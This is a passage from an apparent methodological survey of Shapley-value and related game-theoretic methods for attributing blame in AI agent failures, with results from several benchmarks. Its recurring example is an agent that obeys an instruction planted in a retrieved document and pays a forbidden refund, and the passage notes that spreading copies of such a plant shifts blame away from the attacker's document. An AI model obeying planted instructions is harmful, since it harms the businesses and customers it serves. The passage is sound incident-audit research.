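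Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, examined this problem with faults in mobile phone networks in mind, where a base station's settings affect interference, which affects the signal and then the user's experience. In one example, the outcome is X₁ × X₂, where the inputs are independent and average zero. Knowing X₁ alone doesn't change the expected outcome, so if X₁ joins first, X₂ gets all the credit, although the two play identical roles. In another example, the outcome is (2X₁ + 2X₂)², and X₂ gets three times as much credit as X₁.

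Kelen and colleagues conclude that asymmetric values are not always reliable for root-cause analysis, because an immediate cause can receive much of a root cause's credit. The refund example has the same problem. The distal order puts the prompt first, because it was there before anything else, but this cuts the prompt's share from 0.30 to 0.10. The prompt does most of its damage by making the agent obey the planted instruction, and the distal order assigns all of that damage to the document.

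One proposed solution is to use asymmetric Shapley values only with additive models, whose output is a sum of separate effects, one for each input. An investigator can't make an agent additive after an incident, but can check for joint effects before restricting the orders. If cleaning up two components together reduces the harm by more or less than the sum of the reductions from cleaning up each alone, the order will affect their shares.

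### Testing how much the order matters

Instead of settling on one set of orders, an investigator can vary them and see which shares change. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, provide a way to do this. It combines strict precedence constraints with a positive weight for each component, where a larger weight makes the component likely to join later. The probability of an allowed order is proportional to a product with one factor for each position:

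Π over positions of [ weight of the component in that position / average weight of the components eligible for it ]

A component is eligible for a position if it could come last among the components up to that point without breaking a constraint. If all weights are equal, every factor is 1 and the result is Faigle and Kern's value. No weight is large enough to override a constraint.

Lee and colleagues propose a sensitivity test called priority sweeping, which varies one component's weight from very small to very large and holds the others fixed. In the refund example without constraints, if P has weight w and the others have weight 1, P joins after D with probability w/(w + 1), so P's share is 0.1 + 0.4 × w/(w + 1). As w grows, P's share rises from 0.1 towards 0.5 and D's falls from 0.7 towards 0.3, while T's stays at 0.1. P's share exceeds D's when w is greater than 3, which means P joins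 after D more than three quarters of the time.

A similar sweep of T's weight moves its share between 0 and 0.2, and that share remains the smallest of the three. So the investigator could report that the tool output mattered least in both sweeps, while the ranking of the document and the prompt depends on which of them should get the blame for their joint effect. If the investigator has already measured all eight coalitions, the sweeps require no further reruns.

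A larger weight can lower or raise a component's share, though it is easy to misread as a penalty. Lee and colleagues used larger weights to give less credit to untrusted or copied training data. In one test, eight providers supplied images for training a classifier, and some had copied or modified other providers' images. Ordinary Shapley values gave the copies too much credit, but when the originals had to join first, the copier's value could be negative. Joining late reduces a copy's credit because the copy adds little once the original is present. In the refund case, joining late increases the prompt's blame, because the prompt does more damage when the planted instruction is already there.

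The constraints may also be wrong. Lee and colleagues repeated the census experiment with a more detailed set of constraints, some suggested by an AI, and the shares changed noticeably. They then added or removed single constraints. Most changes shifted the shares by less than 5% overall, but a few had much larger effects. An investigator could test the dependencies in a trace the same way and spend the most time checking the few that affect the shares most.

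Sampling orders for such tests takes some computation but doesn't require rerunning the agent. The algorithm starts with any allowed order and repeatedly proposes swapping two neighbouring components. It rejects any swap that breaks a constraint and accepts other swaps with a probability that depends on the weights.

### How advertisers dealt with order

Advertisers faced a similar problem before AI agents existed. A customer may see a video advertisement, click a search result and visit the company's website before buying, and the advertiser wants to know how much each channel contributed. One simple rule gives all the credit to the first channel. Another, the last-touch rule, gives it all to the last, which is like blaming an incident on the agent's final tool call.

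Zhao, Mahboobi and Bagheri (2018), in *Shapley Value Methods for Attribution Modeling in Online Advertising*, treat the channels as players. The value of a coalition is the revenue from buyers who saw advertisements only on channels in that coalition. With this value function, the Shapley formula reduces to a simple rule:

share of a channel = Σ over all sets S containing the channel of [ revenue from buyers who saw exactly the channels in S / number of channels in S ]

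The simpler formula divides the revenue from each buyer equally among the channels that buyer saw. For a campaign with 18 channels and $14.3 million in revenue, it cut the computing time from 17 hours to about 2 minutes.

Zhao and colleagues consider it a major problem that the ordinary Shapley value ignores the path a buyer took. A display advertisement may be good at introducing a product but poor at closing a sale. Their ordered Shapley value splits each channel's share by its position in the path, so an advertiser can see how much credit came from first contacts and how much from later ones. The parts add up to the channel's ordinary share, so no credit moves between channels. An auditor could use a similar breakdown to show when in a run a component had its effect, without having to decide which joining orders count.

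Molina, Tejada and Weiss (2020), in *Some game theoretic marketing attribution models*, change the list of players. They argue that channel 2 deserves more credit if a buyer sees channel 2, then channel 1, then channel 2 twice more, so they create an extra player for each repetition. To account for order, they also treat the same channel in different positions as separate players. An agent may also call the same tool several times, and treating each call as a separate player would let the investigator identify the call that returned bad data.

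The advertising formula is easy to compute because it uses only purchases that happened. It gives a channel credit for every buyer who saw its advertisement, including those who would have bought anyway. For a single refund, the same rule would split the blame equally among everything in the trace, including a page about opening hours. An audit therefore can't use this value function, although it could report order in the same ways.

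### When position changes what the model does

None of these methods allows for v itself depending on how the components are arranged. Nematov and colleagues found that when two documents each contained the answer to a question, the one that came first got the larger share. In such cases v(S) isn't well defined until the investigator decides where to put each document.

*The Shapley Value for n-Person Games in Generalized Characteristic Function Form* (Nowak and Radzik, 1994) extends the Shapley value to games in which every ordered coalition has its own value. *Implementation and Computation of a Value for Generalized Characteristic Function Games* (Michalak, Szczepański and colleagues, 2014) compares this extension with a later alternative by Sánchez and Bergantiños, using a two-player game. If the players stand for documents and the game's values are divided by ten to give refund rates,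 document A alone leads to a refund 10% of the time and document B alone 20%. With both, the rate is 30% if A comes before B, but 80% if B comes before A.

Nowak and Radzik's value adds each new document at the end and averages the changes. Document A adds 0.1 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, so it gets 0.35. Document B adds 0.2 either way, so it gets 0.2. Sánchez and Bergantiños first average the pair's values over the two orders, which gives 0.55, and then apply the ordinary Shapley formula. A gets 0.225 and B gets 0.325. The two methods therefore disagree about which document contributed more.

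Neither quite fits an audit, because both sets of shares add up to 0.55, the average of the two arrangements. The agent saw only one arrangement. If B came first, the investigator has to explain a rate of 0.8. The investigator can keep the documents in their original positions and use the ordinary formula, which gives A 0.35 and B 0.45. If the arrangement looks suspicious, the investigator can add it as a third component, with the opposite arrangement as its clean version. A then gets about 0.27, B 0.37 and the arrangement 0.17.

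This uses only a few extra coalitions, whereas valuing every ordered coalition quickly becomes impractical, because ten components have 1,024 coalitions but 9,864,101 ordered ones. *The extended Shapley value for generalized cooperative games under precedence constraints* combines ordered coalitions with Faigle and Kern's constraints, which would at least exclude arrangements that could never occur.

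*OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of an item's content from that of its position. In its toy example, items are drawn in sequence: three hats, a bag and two right-hand gloves. A hat has value only if a bag came before it. The ordinary Shapley value gives every item zero, because no subset has any value while the hats come before the bag. OrdShap moves each item to every position, shuffles the others, and averages the item's marginal contributions at each position. The average over all positions measures the effect of the item's content, and a straight line fitted to the averages at each position shows whether the item matters more earlier or later. In the example, this method shows that the hats and the bag would have been valuable in another order.

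Hill and colleagues also applied the method to a model that predicts how long a patient will stay in hospital, and found that reordering the patient's tests and medications often changed the prediction. Shuffling makes sense for an agent's search results, which could easily have arrived in a different order. It makes much less sense for a whole trace, because a tool's output can't come before the call that requested it.

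### Computing shares from a single trace

In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue that knowing which agents took part isn't enough to determine what each one contributed, because the same set of agents can have different effects depending on who acts first, who receives which message, and what later agents do with it. Rerunning a team without one agent also changes the context for every agent after it, so their method, SLIC, computes shares from the original trace alone.

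SLIC starts from a rubric, a list of points that earn or lose marks. A language model finds the statements in the final output that meet each point and traces them back through the earlier messages, recording which agent produced each statement and which earlier statements that agent used. SLIC then uses these links to find which groups of agents were sufficient to produce each point. If agents B and E were sufficient without C, it drops the group of B, C and E, so C gets no credit for a redundant paraphrase. The value of a coalition is the total marks it could have earned, and the usual Shapley formula then gives the shares.

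In one example, a diagnosis worth 10 marks could come either from A and B together or from C alone. C gets 6.67 of those marks, and A and B get 1.67 each. A prescription worth 20 marks needed A, B and D, so each of them gets 6.67. The totals are 8.33 for A, 8.33 for B, 6.67 for C and 6.67 for D.

Jiang and colleagues compared SLIC with exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions, each answered by a team of three agents. SLIC used 85.7% fewer API calls (requests to a language model), as expected, because it examines one set of agents instead of all seven non-empty ones. SLIC's average rank correlation with the exact shares was 0.814, compared with 0.575 for leave-one-out and 0.479 for a language model that judged the contributions directly. With four agents, SLIC's correlation fell to 0.665.

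These tests provide little evidence about whether order matters, because the three agents worked independently on separate parts of each question and a program then combined their answers. Jiang and colleagues designed the tests this way to satisfy the assumptions under which they proved that SLIC's shares equal the ordinary Shapley values. Those assumptions are that whether the team achieves a result depends only on which agents take part, that the trace shows everything relevant, and that no message hides another or changes its effect by coming earlier or later. SLIC was developed mainly because real teams often violate these assumptions, so the proof doesn't cover the cases the method is mainly meant for.

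A second experiment used four workflows in which the agents did depend on each other. The researchers inserted false statements into one agent's output at a time and measured how far the team's score dropped. The average correlation between these drops and SLIC's shares was 0.87 for medium and strong errors, and 0.61 for weak ones. Some agents contributed little content but could still ruin the result if they failed. In an audit, an agent that only approves or forwards requests might get a small share even though it could have stopped the harm.

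The links themselves seem fairly accurate. When the researchers removed the statements that a link depended on and reran the agent, the result usually disappeared, which confirmed 149 of 160 links. But this test can't find links that the method missed. In one case, two agents had each suggested the correct diagnosis, and SLIC credited only one. It also made errors on points that lose marks. Once, all three agents failed to oppose an unproven treatment, and SLIC assigned the whole penalty to the agent that had discussed the treatment most explicitly. Such errors are especially serious for audits, which are mostly about harm and often involve failures to act.

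In the refund case, the prompt was dangerous partly because it set no limit on refunds. Such an omission is hard to trace because it leaves no text for later messages to quote. Reruns with a strict prompt reveal its effect, but a model that reads only the trace could easily miss it.

The choice of model also affects the explanation more than the shares. When Jiang and colleagues analysed the same traces with four other models, the agents' rankings correlated with the original ones at 0.82 to 0.96, but the overlap between individual links was as low as 6%, partly because the models divided the same reasoning into different steps. An auditor could use SLIC to decide which agents to examine first, particularly if the original model is no longer available for reruns. But the links it finds are one model's interpretation of the trace, so the auditor shouldn't present them as an established chain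 of causes.

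## Does grouping or splitting components change the shares?

Like the models that Jiang and colleagues compared, investigators can divide the same trace into components in different ways. A retrieved document could be one component, ten separate passages, or part of a single component called "search results". The Shapley formula works for any of these divisions, but the resulting shares can be very different, even when everyone agrees on how the harm happened.

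### Cutting and copying a document

Suppose an agent pays a forbidden refund only if a loose prompt P and a planted document D are both present. Because the refund requires both, each gets a Shapley share of 1/2.

Suppose the investigator's software cuts D into two passages, perhaps a claim to come from the finance department and a request for the payment, and the agent pays only if it reads both. The refund now needs three components, and whichever joins last gets all the credit. Each is last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3 and the document's total rises to 2/3. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives the same example for companies that sell training data. A seller who registers under two names can collect 2/3 of the payment instead of 1/2.

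Copying the document has the opposite effect. Suppose the agent retrieves two copies of D, and either copy is enough to produce the outcome when P is present. P completes the combination unless it joins first. It joins first in a third of the orders, so P gets 2/3. The copies get 1/6 each, and the document's total falls to 1/3.

In both cases, the same text misled the same agent. The totals change because the formula averages over joining orders, and a longer list gives the document more places in each order. Whether the extra places raise or lower the document's total depends on how it combines with P. If P and D can each cause the refund alone, the results are reversed. When D is split into two passages that work only together, P gets the credit unless both passages have already joined, so the document gets 1/3. When D is listed as two copies, any of the three components can cause the refund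 alone and the first to join gets the credit, so the document gets 2/3.

| | D as one component | D as two necessary passages | D as two sufficient copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund needs both P and D | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Either P or D is enough | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that in a submodular game, where a player adds less as more players join, a player who makes a copy never ends up with a lower total. The game in the bottom row of the table is submodular, but the one in the top row isn't, because D adds nothing alone and everything once P is there.

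In the refund example from the first section, the document's share was 0.50. Of that, 0.2 is the document's separate effect, which stays with the document however the investigator divides it. The other 0.3 is half of its joint effects with the prompt (0.4) and the tool output (0.2). If the investigator splits the document into two passages that are both necessary, the passages together receive two thirds of those joint effects, and the document's total share rises to 0.60. If the document consists of two copies that are counted separately, they together receive only one third, and the total falls to 0.40.

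| How the list shows the document | Prompt | Document (total) | Tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Two passages, both needed | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Two copies, either enough | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Three copies, any one enough | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

With three copies, the prompt overtakes the document as the largest cause. An attacker who plants the same instruction in more places would therefore get less of the blame, even though the attack is harder to stop.

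The precedence constraints that Lee and colleagues used for copies don't solve this. If the refund needs P and either the original or its copy, P still joins after the original in two of the three orders that place the original before the copy. P's share therefore stays at 2/3, and the original gets the 1/3 that it previously split with the copy.

### Letting components join as a group

Guillermo Owen proposed a version of the Shapley value in 1977 for players who belong to groups. The groups join in random order, and all members of one group join, also in random order, before the next group starts. *The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure* (Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, 2008) describes this as applying the Shapley value twice, first among the groups and then within each one.

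If the two passages form one group and P forms another, P can no longer join between them. Four orders remain, and P comes last in two of them, so it gets 1/2 and the passages get 1/4 each. With two copies, P gets the credit whenever the document's group joins first, which is again half of the time. The document's total is therefore 1/2 in both cases. A group's total under the Owen value is always the Shapley value it would have as a single component, so cutting or copying within the group can't change it. In the refund example, every row of the table goes back to 0.30, 0.50 and 0.10. (Cluster Shapley gives groups the same totals.)

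The Owen value also requires testing fewer coalitions, because at most one group is partly present in each coalition. Twenty components in four groups of five require 976 coalitions instead of more than a million.

John Harsanyi objected that this kind of grouping penalises people for forming a group. If three people are all necessary, each gets 1/3, but if two of them form a group, they get 1/2 between them instead of 2/3. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga also study values that weight each group by its size, which would give the pair 2/3 again. Weighting by size seems fair for two people who each did something necessary, but it makes little sense for two halves of a document, because the number of parts depends on the software's settings.

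#### Isolated groups and networks

Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze proposed a different value for groups in 1974, in which each group uses the ordinary Shapley formula to divide only what it could produce alone. *The proportional partitional Shapley value* (Alonso-Meijide, Carreras and colleagues, 2014) compares it with the Owen value in a game where one player has two right gloves, two others have one left glove each, and every matching pair is worth 1. If the first player forms a group with one of the others, the Aumann–Drèze value gives each of them 1/2 and the third player nothing, because it counts only the pair of gloves inside the group. The Owen value divides the worth of both pairs, giving 1 to the first player and 1/2 to each of the others.

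When the refund needs both the prompt and the document, and they are in separate groups, the Aumann–Drèze value gives every component zero, although the refund happened. In the worked example, with the prompt and tool output in one group and the document in another, it assigns 0.1 to the prompt, 0.2 to the document and nothing to the tool output, leaving 0.6 of the 0.9 unassigned. This value would suit a pipeline whose parts work separately, such as two agents that serve different customers and share no data. Auditors can also use it to measure how much harm each group would have caused if everything outside it had been clean.

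Roger Myerson's value, from 1977, uses a network of links instead of groups. If the links within a coalition don't connect all its members, the coalition is worth the sum of what its connected pieces would produce separately. The ordinary Shapley formula then gives the shares. Suppose the loose prompt belongs to one agent, another agent reads the planted document, and the two communicate only through a third agent, the relay. The prompt and the document can't combine without the relay, so each of the three gets 1/3.

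The Myerson value assumes that every influence travels along a link on the investigator's diagram. The links have no direction in the version Lu and colleagues use, even though a document can influence an agent but not the other way round. A single agent's model receives the prompt and documents in the same input, so every component is linked to every other and the Myerson value equals the Shapley value. Splitting a document can still change the shares under the Myerson value. If the prompt and two passages are all necessary, each gets 1/3 in any network that connects them.

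Lu and colleagues found that Shapley, Owen and Myerson rankings mostly agreed, but they used a fixed list of agents, so their result doesn't show whether splitting or copying an agent would change the shares.

### Can another formula avoid the problem?

Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, call a rule splitting-proof if no player can gain by splitting into several, and merging-proof if no players can gain by merging into one. They prove that no rule that ignores the players' names can be both. In the document example, any rule that assigns all of the harm and treats interchangeable components alike must give 1/2 each to two necessary components and 1/3 each to three. Cutting the document in two therefore raises its total share from 1/2 to 2/3 under every such rule, including Shapley's.

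Splitting one player into several can increase their combined Shapley value, and so can merging several players into one. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) shows that the effect of a split can reverse when the number of votes required changes slightly. In one example, three parties have two seats each, and one of them splits into two one-seat parties. If a bill needs all six votes, the split raises that party's total Shapley value from 1/3 to 1/2. If it needs five votes, the total falls to 1/6, and if it needs four, the total stays at 1/3. In these voting games, splitting in two can at most double a player's total, but can reduce it by a factor that grows with the number of players.

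Aziz and colleagues also prove that it is NP-hard to find out whether a player has any beneficial split. *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* (Rey and Rothe, 2013) strengthens that result. These proofs give an audit little protection because they concern the hardest cases, and a company with a few components under review can try the possible ways of listing them.

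When an incident has n components and all are necessary, splitting one into k necessary parts multiplies its total share by nk/(n + k − 1), as Burnat and Davidson show. With ten components, splitting one into three such parts raises its total share from 0.10 to 0.25.

The Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally, responds differently to splitting. If the refund needs P and all of D, splitting D into two passages leaves D's total at 1/2, and splitting it into three lowers the total to 3/8. But Banzhaf values don't have to add up to the total effect. With two passages, P and each passage get 1/4, so a quarter of the harm is unassigned.

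#### Groups that resist splitting

Recent work on data markets tries to prevent sellers from exploiting these effects. Lee, Tang and colleagues describe a "shell company attack" in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025), in which the owner of a dataset divides it among several subsidiaries. If each subsidiary counts as one player, this raises the owner's expected total under a condition that often holds when more data of the same kind brings diminishing improvements. To prevent this, they compute a Shapley value for every data point and add up the values in each group. They prove that this is the only method that satisfies group versions of Shapley's axioms and keeps a group's total the same however the others divide their data.

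But adding up members' values only works if everyone agrees on the smallest unit. An image dataset has a natural unit, the single image, but text doesn't, because an investigator could divide it into words, sentences or passages. In the document example, adding up the passages' values gives 2/3 again, the result the Owen value was meant to correct. The Owen value's totals stay the same when someone splits a document within a group, but they change when someone redraws the groups.

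van den Brink and Dietz (2014), in *Union Values for Games with Coalition Structure*, compare these two ways of scoring a group, as a single player or as the sum of its members. The axioms behind them differ only in a condition on collusion between players. So the mathematics can show exactly what an investigator accepts with each method, but not which one is right for a particular incident.

Burnat and Davidson's method groups items that the evidence suggests are copies or variants, normally keeps one copy from each set of exact duplicates, and computes shares for the groups. They tested it on an artificial classification task with eight data sellers. When one seller spread duplicated data over two names, its payment changed by a factor of 1.74 under ordinary Shapley values and 0.96 under the new method.

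The grouping method failed when a seller divided different examples among three accounts without copying any. The seller's payment rose by a factor of 1.6 with or without grouping, because nothing in the data showed that the accounts had the same owner. The gain disappeared once the researchers supplied the true ownership. Looser matching increased the factor to 1.84 because it grouped data from unrelated sellers.

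In an audit, software that groups text by similarity, as Cluster Shapley does, may put a planted page in the same group as the genuine one. It will also fail to connect two differently worded passages that an attacker uploaded from separate accounts. Upload records, account details and contracts are better evidence of common control than similar wording.

### Who gains from the choice of list?

Sellers in a data market want large shares, but companies under investigation want small ones, so the incentives are reversed. Suppose a harmful payment needed four things: a weakness in the vendor's model, a loose prompt and a missing filter on the deployer's side, and a bad document from a data supplier. Correcting any one of them would have prevented the payment. The investigator could still report any of these results:

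| List or grouping | Vendor | Deployer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four components, no groups | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Owen value, grouped by who controls each component | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Owen value, grouped by who could have repaired it | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| No groups, document cut into three necessary passages | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| No groups, document present as two sufficient copies | 3/10 | 3/5 | 1/10 |
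| No groups, model left off the list | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The third row assumes that the deployer could have removed the document from its search index, so the document joins the prompt and the filter in one group. The supplier's figure is the document's share within that group. The vendor's blame doubles from 1/4 to 1/2, although its model has not changed, because the vendor now shares the blame with only one other group.

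In this example, each company benefits from combining its own faults into one component and listing everyone else's separately. For duplicates, the supplier would prefer the investigator to count every copy. The list can also favour one side unintentionally. If the logging software stores the system prompt as one block but saves each retrieved passage separately, an investigator who copies the log's structure will divide the supplier's material more finely than the deployer's. The company that runs the logging system, often the vendor or the deployer, has then influenced the shares before the audit begins.

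The investigator therefore needs a reason for the grouping that doesn't depend on the log's format. Grouping by control makes sense if the audit is meant to find which organisation's faults contributed to the harm. Grouping by who could have made the repair makes more sense if the aim is to decide who should act to prevent a recurrence. The two can give different answers for the same document, as the table shows. The investigator has to apply the chosen reason to everyone. If the deployer's prompt and filter form one group because the same company controls them, two faults in the vendor's model should form one group as well.

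The investigator can fix the list of components, the groups and the reasons for them before calculating any shares, as with the outcome and the removal rule. This prevents anyone from choosing a list after seeing the shares it produces, but a company that knows its faults were all necessary for the outcome can still predict which list will favour it without rerunning the agent. The list should therefore come from someone with no stake in the result, or from an agreement among all the companies involved.

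The investigator can also report the shares under several reasonable groupings. This takes no new reruns if the investigator has already measured every coalition of the smallest components. In the worked refund example, the tool output has the smallest share in all four versions of the list, so the investigator can report that with some confidence. The document's lead over the prompt is less secure because it disappears with three copies. In the example with three companies, no ranking holds across the first three rows of the table, so the investigator shouldn't report one.

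Next to the shares, the investigator can publish rates of harm that don't depend on how the components are listed. With three companies, there are eight combinations in which each company's components are either all as they were in the incident or all clean, and the investigator can measure the rate of harm for each. Cutting a document into passages or counting its copies separately doesn't change these rates.

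## Does the method find the right cause when the cause is known?

In a real incident, investigators can't check a method's answer against a known cause. Adding up the Shapley values doesn't help, because they sum to the total effect whether or not the list of components includes the true cause. Researchers therefore test a method by planting a fault that makes a successful run fail, then seeing whether the method finds it. Shapley values do very well in one such test with simulated payments, but the agents in it are simple programs. Tests with language models are harder to interpret, partly because experts often disagree about what went wrong.

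### Planted faults in a payment system

In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma simulates agents that each handle the payment for one order. Messages about the payment go to a payment processor, an accounting ledger, a business-management system and a bank feed. The simulator can delay, duplicate, lose or reorder these messages, post only half of a ledger entry, or show the agent outdated information. The loss is how much worse off the merchant ends up than under a reference policy that knows when the payment will settle. Because the agents are fixed programs, an investigator can restore one lost message, rerun the episode once, and get the exact effect.

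The components are individual faults, such as one lost message. Sharma first tried types of fault, such as "delay", but the types affect each other. For example, a duplicate's arrival time depends on how late the original was. Combining the separately computed types failed to reproduce the real sequence of messages in 199 of 240 episodes, while using individual faults reproduced it in all 240.

Sharma planted faults in cases that the agent had handled without loss. In 169 episodes, one fault causes the loss. In 126 "conjunctive" episodes, two faults cause it only together, as in the AND case from the first section. In 70 overdetermined episodes, either of two faults is enough to cause it. In the other 180, no fault matters and the agent loses money through its own decisions.

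Besides the real cause, every episode contains distractors, which are faults that Sharma had checked were harmless. In an earlier version without distractors, a rule that blamed the earliest faulty message scored 100%, because the real cause was the only fault.

Sharma compared seven methods. Two are rules of thumb. One blames the agent's last irreversible action, and the other blames the first message that was late or missing. The agent-only method replaces each of the agent's steps with an alternative and measures the loss avoided, but it can't repair messages. Single-fault repair applies leave-one-out to messages, and the greedy method combines the scores for steps and messages in one list. The sixth method looks for a minimal sufficient repair, trying the smallest sets of messages first.

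The seventh method, joint Shapley, first reruns the same agent with every message repaired. The resulting fall in the loss is the infrastructure effect, which the Shapley formula divides among the messages. The remaining loss either comes from the agent's decisions or would occur even under the best available policy. An earlier version ranked steps and messages together by score and got every overdetermined episode wrong, because a step assigned the whole loss outranked two messages assigned half each.

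| Method | One fault | Conjunctive | Overdetermined | Agent at fault | Loss removed | Reruns per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last action | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |
| First late or missing message | 7% | 13% | 53% | 0% | 12.5% | 1.0 |
| Agent-only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 70.5 |
| Single-fault repair | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 82.4% | 8.4 |
| Greedy | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 82.4% | 78.0 |
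| Minimal sufficient repair | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Joint Shapley | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 280.1 |

The middle four columns show how often each method's top candidate was a true cause. The last two appear to come from a different set of episodes, with infrastructure losses of $82,488.60. They show how much of that loss is removed by repairing what each method identifies as the cause, and how many reruns the method needs.

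#### Blame for whatever is on the list

The agent-only method identified the agent as the cause in all 365 episodes with planted message faults, and attributed to it $114,383.40 in losses that the faults had caused. Sharma points out that the method had to fail here because it can change only the agent's steps, so it cannot identify a lost message as the cause. The experiment measured only how much money was misattributed in this simulation.

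Sharma argues that Shah's method has the same limitation, but didn't test Shah's system. The criticism is slightly unfair because Shah's software can also replace a tool's result, although its attribution scores come from resampling the agent's actions.

One of Sharma's episodes concerns an order worth $24.99. The payment settles, but the message telling the processor gets lost, the bank feed delivers its messages in the wrong order, and there are five other faults. The agent keeps checking the processor, sees no settlement and escalates the case, which leaves the merchant $28.00 behind the reference.

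The same agent loses nothing when every message is repaired, so the infrastructure effect is the full $28. Neither the lost message nor the reordering causes a loss alone. Whichever of the two is added second raises the loss by $28, and each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets $14. The other five faults get zero.

The agent-only method instead attributes the $28 loss to the agent's first decision, because shipping the goods immediately would have avoided the loss. But at that point the agent had no evidence that the customer had paid.

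Shapley values don't prevent this kind of error, because the shares would add up to $28 even if investigators included only the agent's steps. Investigators can reduce the risk by also including messages, tool outputs and other events outside the agent's control, even if they first suspect the agent.

#### Where single repairs fail

Single-fault repair finds every conjunctive cause and no overdetermined one, as leave-one-out does in the AND and OR cases. The 27.8% interaction rate from the first section comes from 320 episodes with infrastructure losses and no planted cause. All single-fault repairs scored zero in only 5.6% of those episodes. The simpler method is therefore often good enough to find something to repair, much as leave-one-out and Shapley values gave similar rankings in the agent teams that Lu and colleagues studied.

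The minimal repair and the Shapley values are both always right in this test, but the Shapley values take about 120 times as many reruns. An episode with eight faulty messages has 256 coalitions, and the exact Shapley formula needs the outcome of each one. The search for a minimal repair stops at the first set of messages that works, and that set never had more than two messages.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because, when every rerun is exact, planting the faults and finding them involve almost the same test. Sharma planted faults and confirmed that the loss appeared, while the search for a minimal repair removes faults and confirms that the loss disappears. The results confirm that the logic works and that simpler methods fail where theory predicts, but they can't show how often either method would be right about an agent whose behavior varies between reruns.

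Sharma acknowledges that the study covers a single environment and no language models. The faults can harm the agent only by changing its observations, and the agent-only method has only seven alternative actions to choose from.

### Tests with language-model agents

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 traces of failed runs by teams of agents, uses human judgement instead of planted causes. Annotators marked the earliest step whose correction would, in their view, have led to success. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) report in *CausalFlow* that the best models reading these traces found the marked step only 14.2% of the time.

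Some of the errors were due to the prompts and the labels. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps and gave GPT-4o a short version of the annotators' instructions, which raised its accuracy on one part of the benchmark from 6% to 24%. They also reviewed 29 traces and found the step the annotators had marked doubtful in 14. In nine of those, the agents had tried several plans, each of which could contain its own decisive mistake. GPT-5 found the marked step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones.

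Later methods do better. *AgenTracer* (2025) trains a small model on runs with deliberately injected errors, and that model outperformed much larger general models on Who&When by up to 18%. On Wizwand's leaderboard for automatically designed teams, *Trajectory Attribution on Who&When Algorithm-Generated n=126*, the top entry from May 2026, FALAT, identifies the right agent in 68% of cases and apparently the right step in 46%. For teams designed by hand, Wizwand's *Trajectory Attribution on Who&When n=58 (Hand-Crafted)* lists 73% for the agent and apparently 29% for the step.

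#### When experts disagree

A score of 100% may not be a sensible goal, because there may be no single correct step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents MP-Bench, a benchmark of 289 traces in which three experts independently marked every step they considered faulty. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, and 56.1% were marked by just one.

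The experts sometimes disagreed about what the agents should have done. One might expect a team to search the web first, while another might accept a team that starts by writing code. An investigator also has to decide what the agent should have done when writing the clean version of a step, so more reruns won't settle the disagreement.

In and colleagues ran each model three times and ranked the steps by how often the model identified them as the cause. They compared this ranking with the experts' using a score that is 1 for a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on hand-designed teams, where random guessing scored 0.13, and 0.79 on automatically designed teams, where random guessing scored 0.31. Combining models from different companies gave better results than running one model three times.

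In and colleagues conclude that models are much better at this task than Who&When suggested. But their test measures agreement with experts, who also only read the traces. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that you can't tell from reading a finished trace whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it.

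*Who&When Pro* (2026) also uses planted causes. It replays the start of a successful run exactly, injects an error, and lets the run fail. This produced 12,326 failed runs with known errors.

### What a fault does to later steps

Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, planted faults in agents that answer a question through several searches. In one experiment, they changed a name or other fact in a search result and let the agent continue. The agents, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-4o-mini, still answered correctly in about 70% of cases when the fault was in the first or second search, and in 27% when it was in the third.

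The researchers tried three main ways to find the faulty search in the failed runs. The first had a language model read the trace. The second repaired one search, kept all later searches as recorded, and had the agent answer again. The third also repaired one search, but let the agent redo everything after it. All three methods had access to the correct answer.

| Location of the fault | Model reads the trace | Repair one search, keep the rest | Repair one search, redo the rest |
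|---|---|---|---|
| First search (91 failures) | 43% | 88% | 92% |
| Second search (51 failures) | 49% | 59% | 14% |
| Third search (35 failures) | 57% | Not tested | Not tested |

Both repair methods start with the first search and stop as soon as a repair restores the correct answer, which helps them when the fault is in the first search. This probably also explains the 14%. If the agent redoes everything after the first search, it also repeats the faulty second search, this time with clean documents, so the answer is correct and the first search is blamed.

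Keeping the later searches avoids that mistake but can cause another. If the first result misled the agent, it may have searched for the wrong thing afterward, so repairing that result alone may not restore the answer.

In one case, the agent was asked about the president of a country, and the planted fault replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the second search. The agent then reported that it couldn't find the president's name. Only the method that kept the later searches attributed this failure to the second search. The method that redid the later searches attributed it to the first, and the model that read the trace attributed it to the third.

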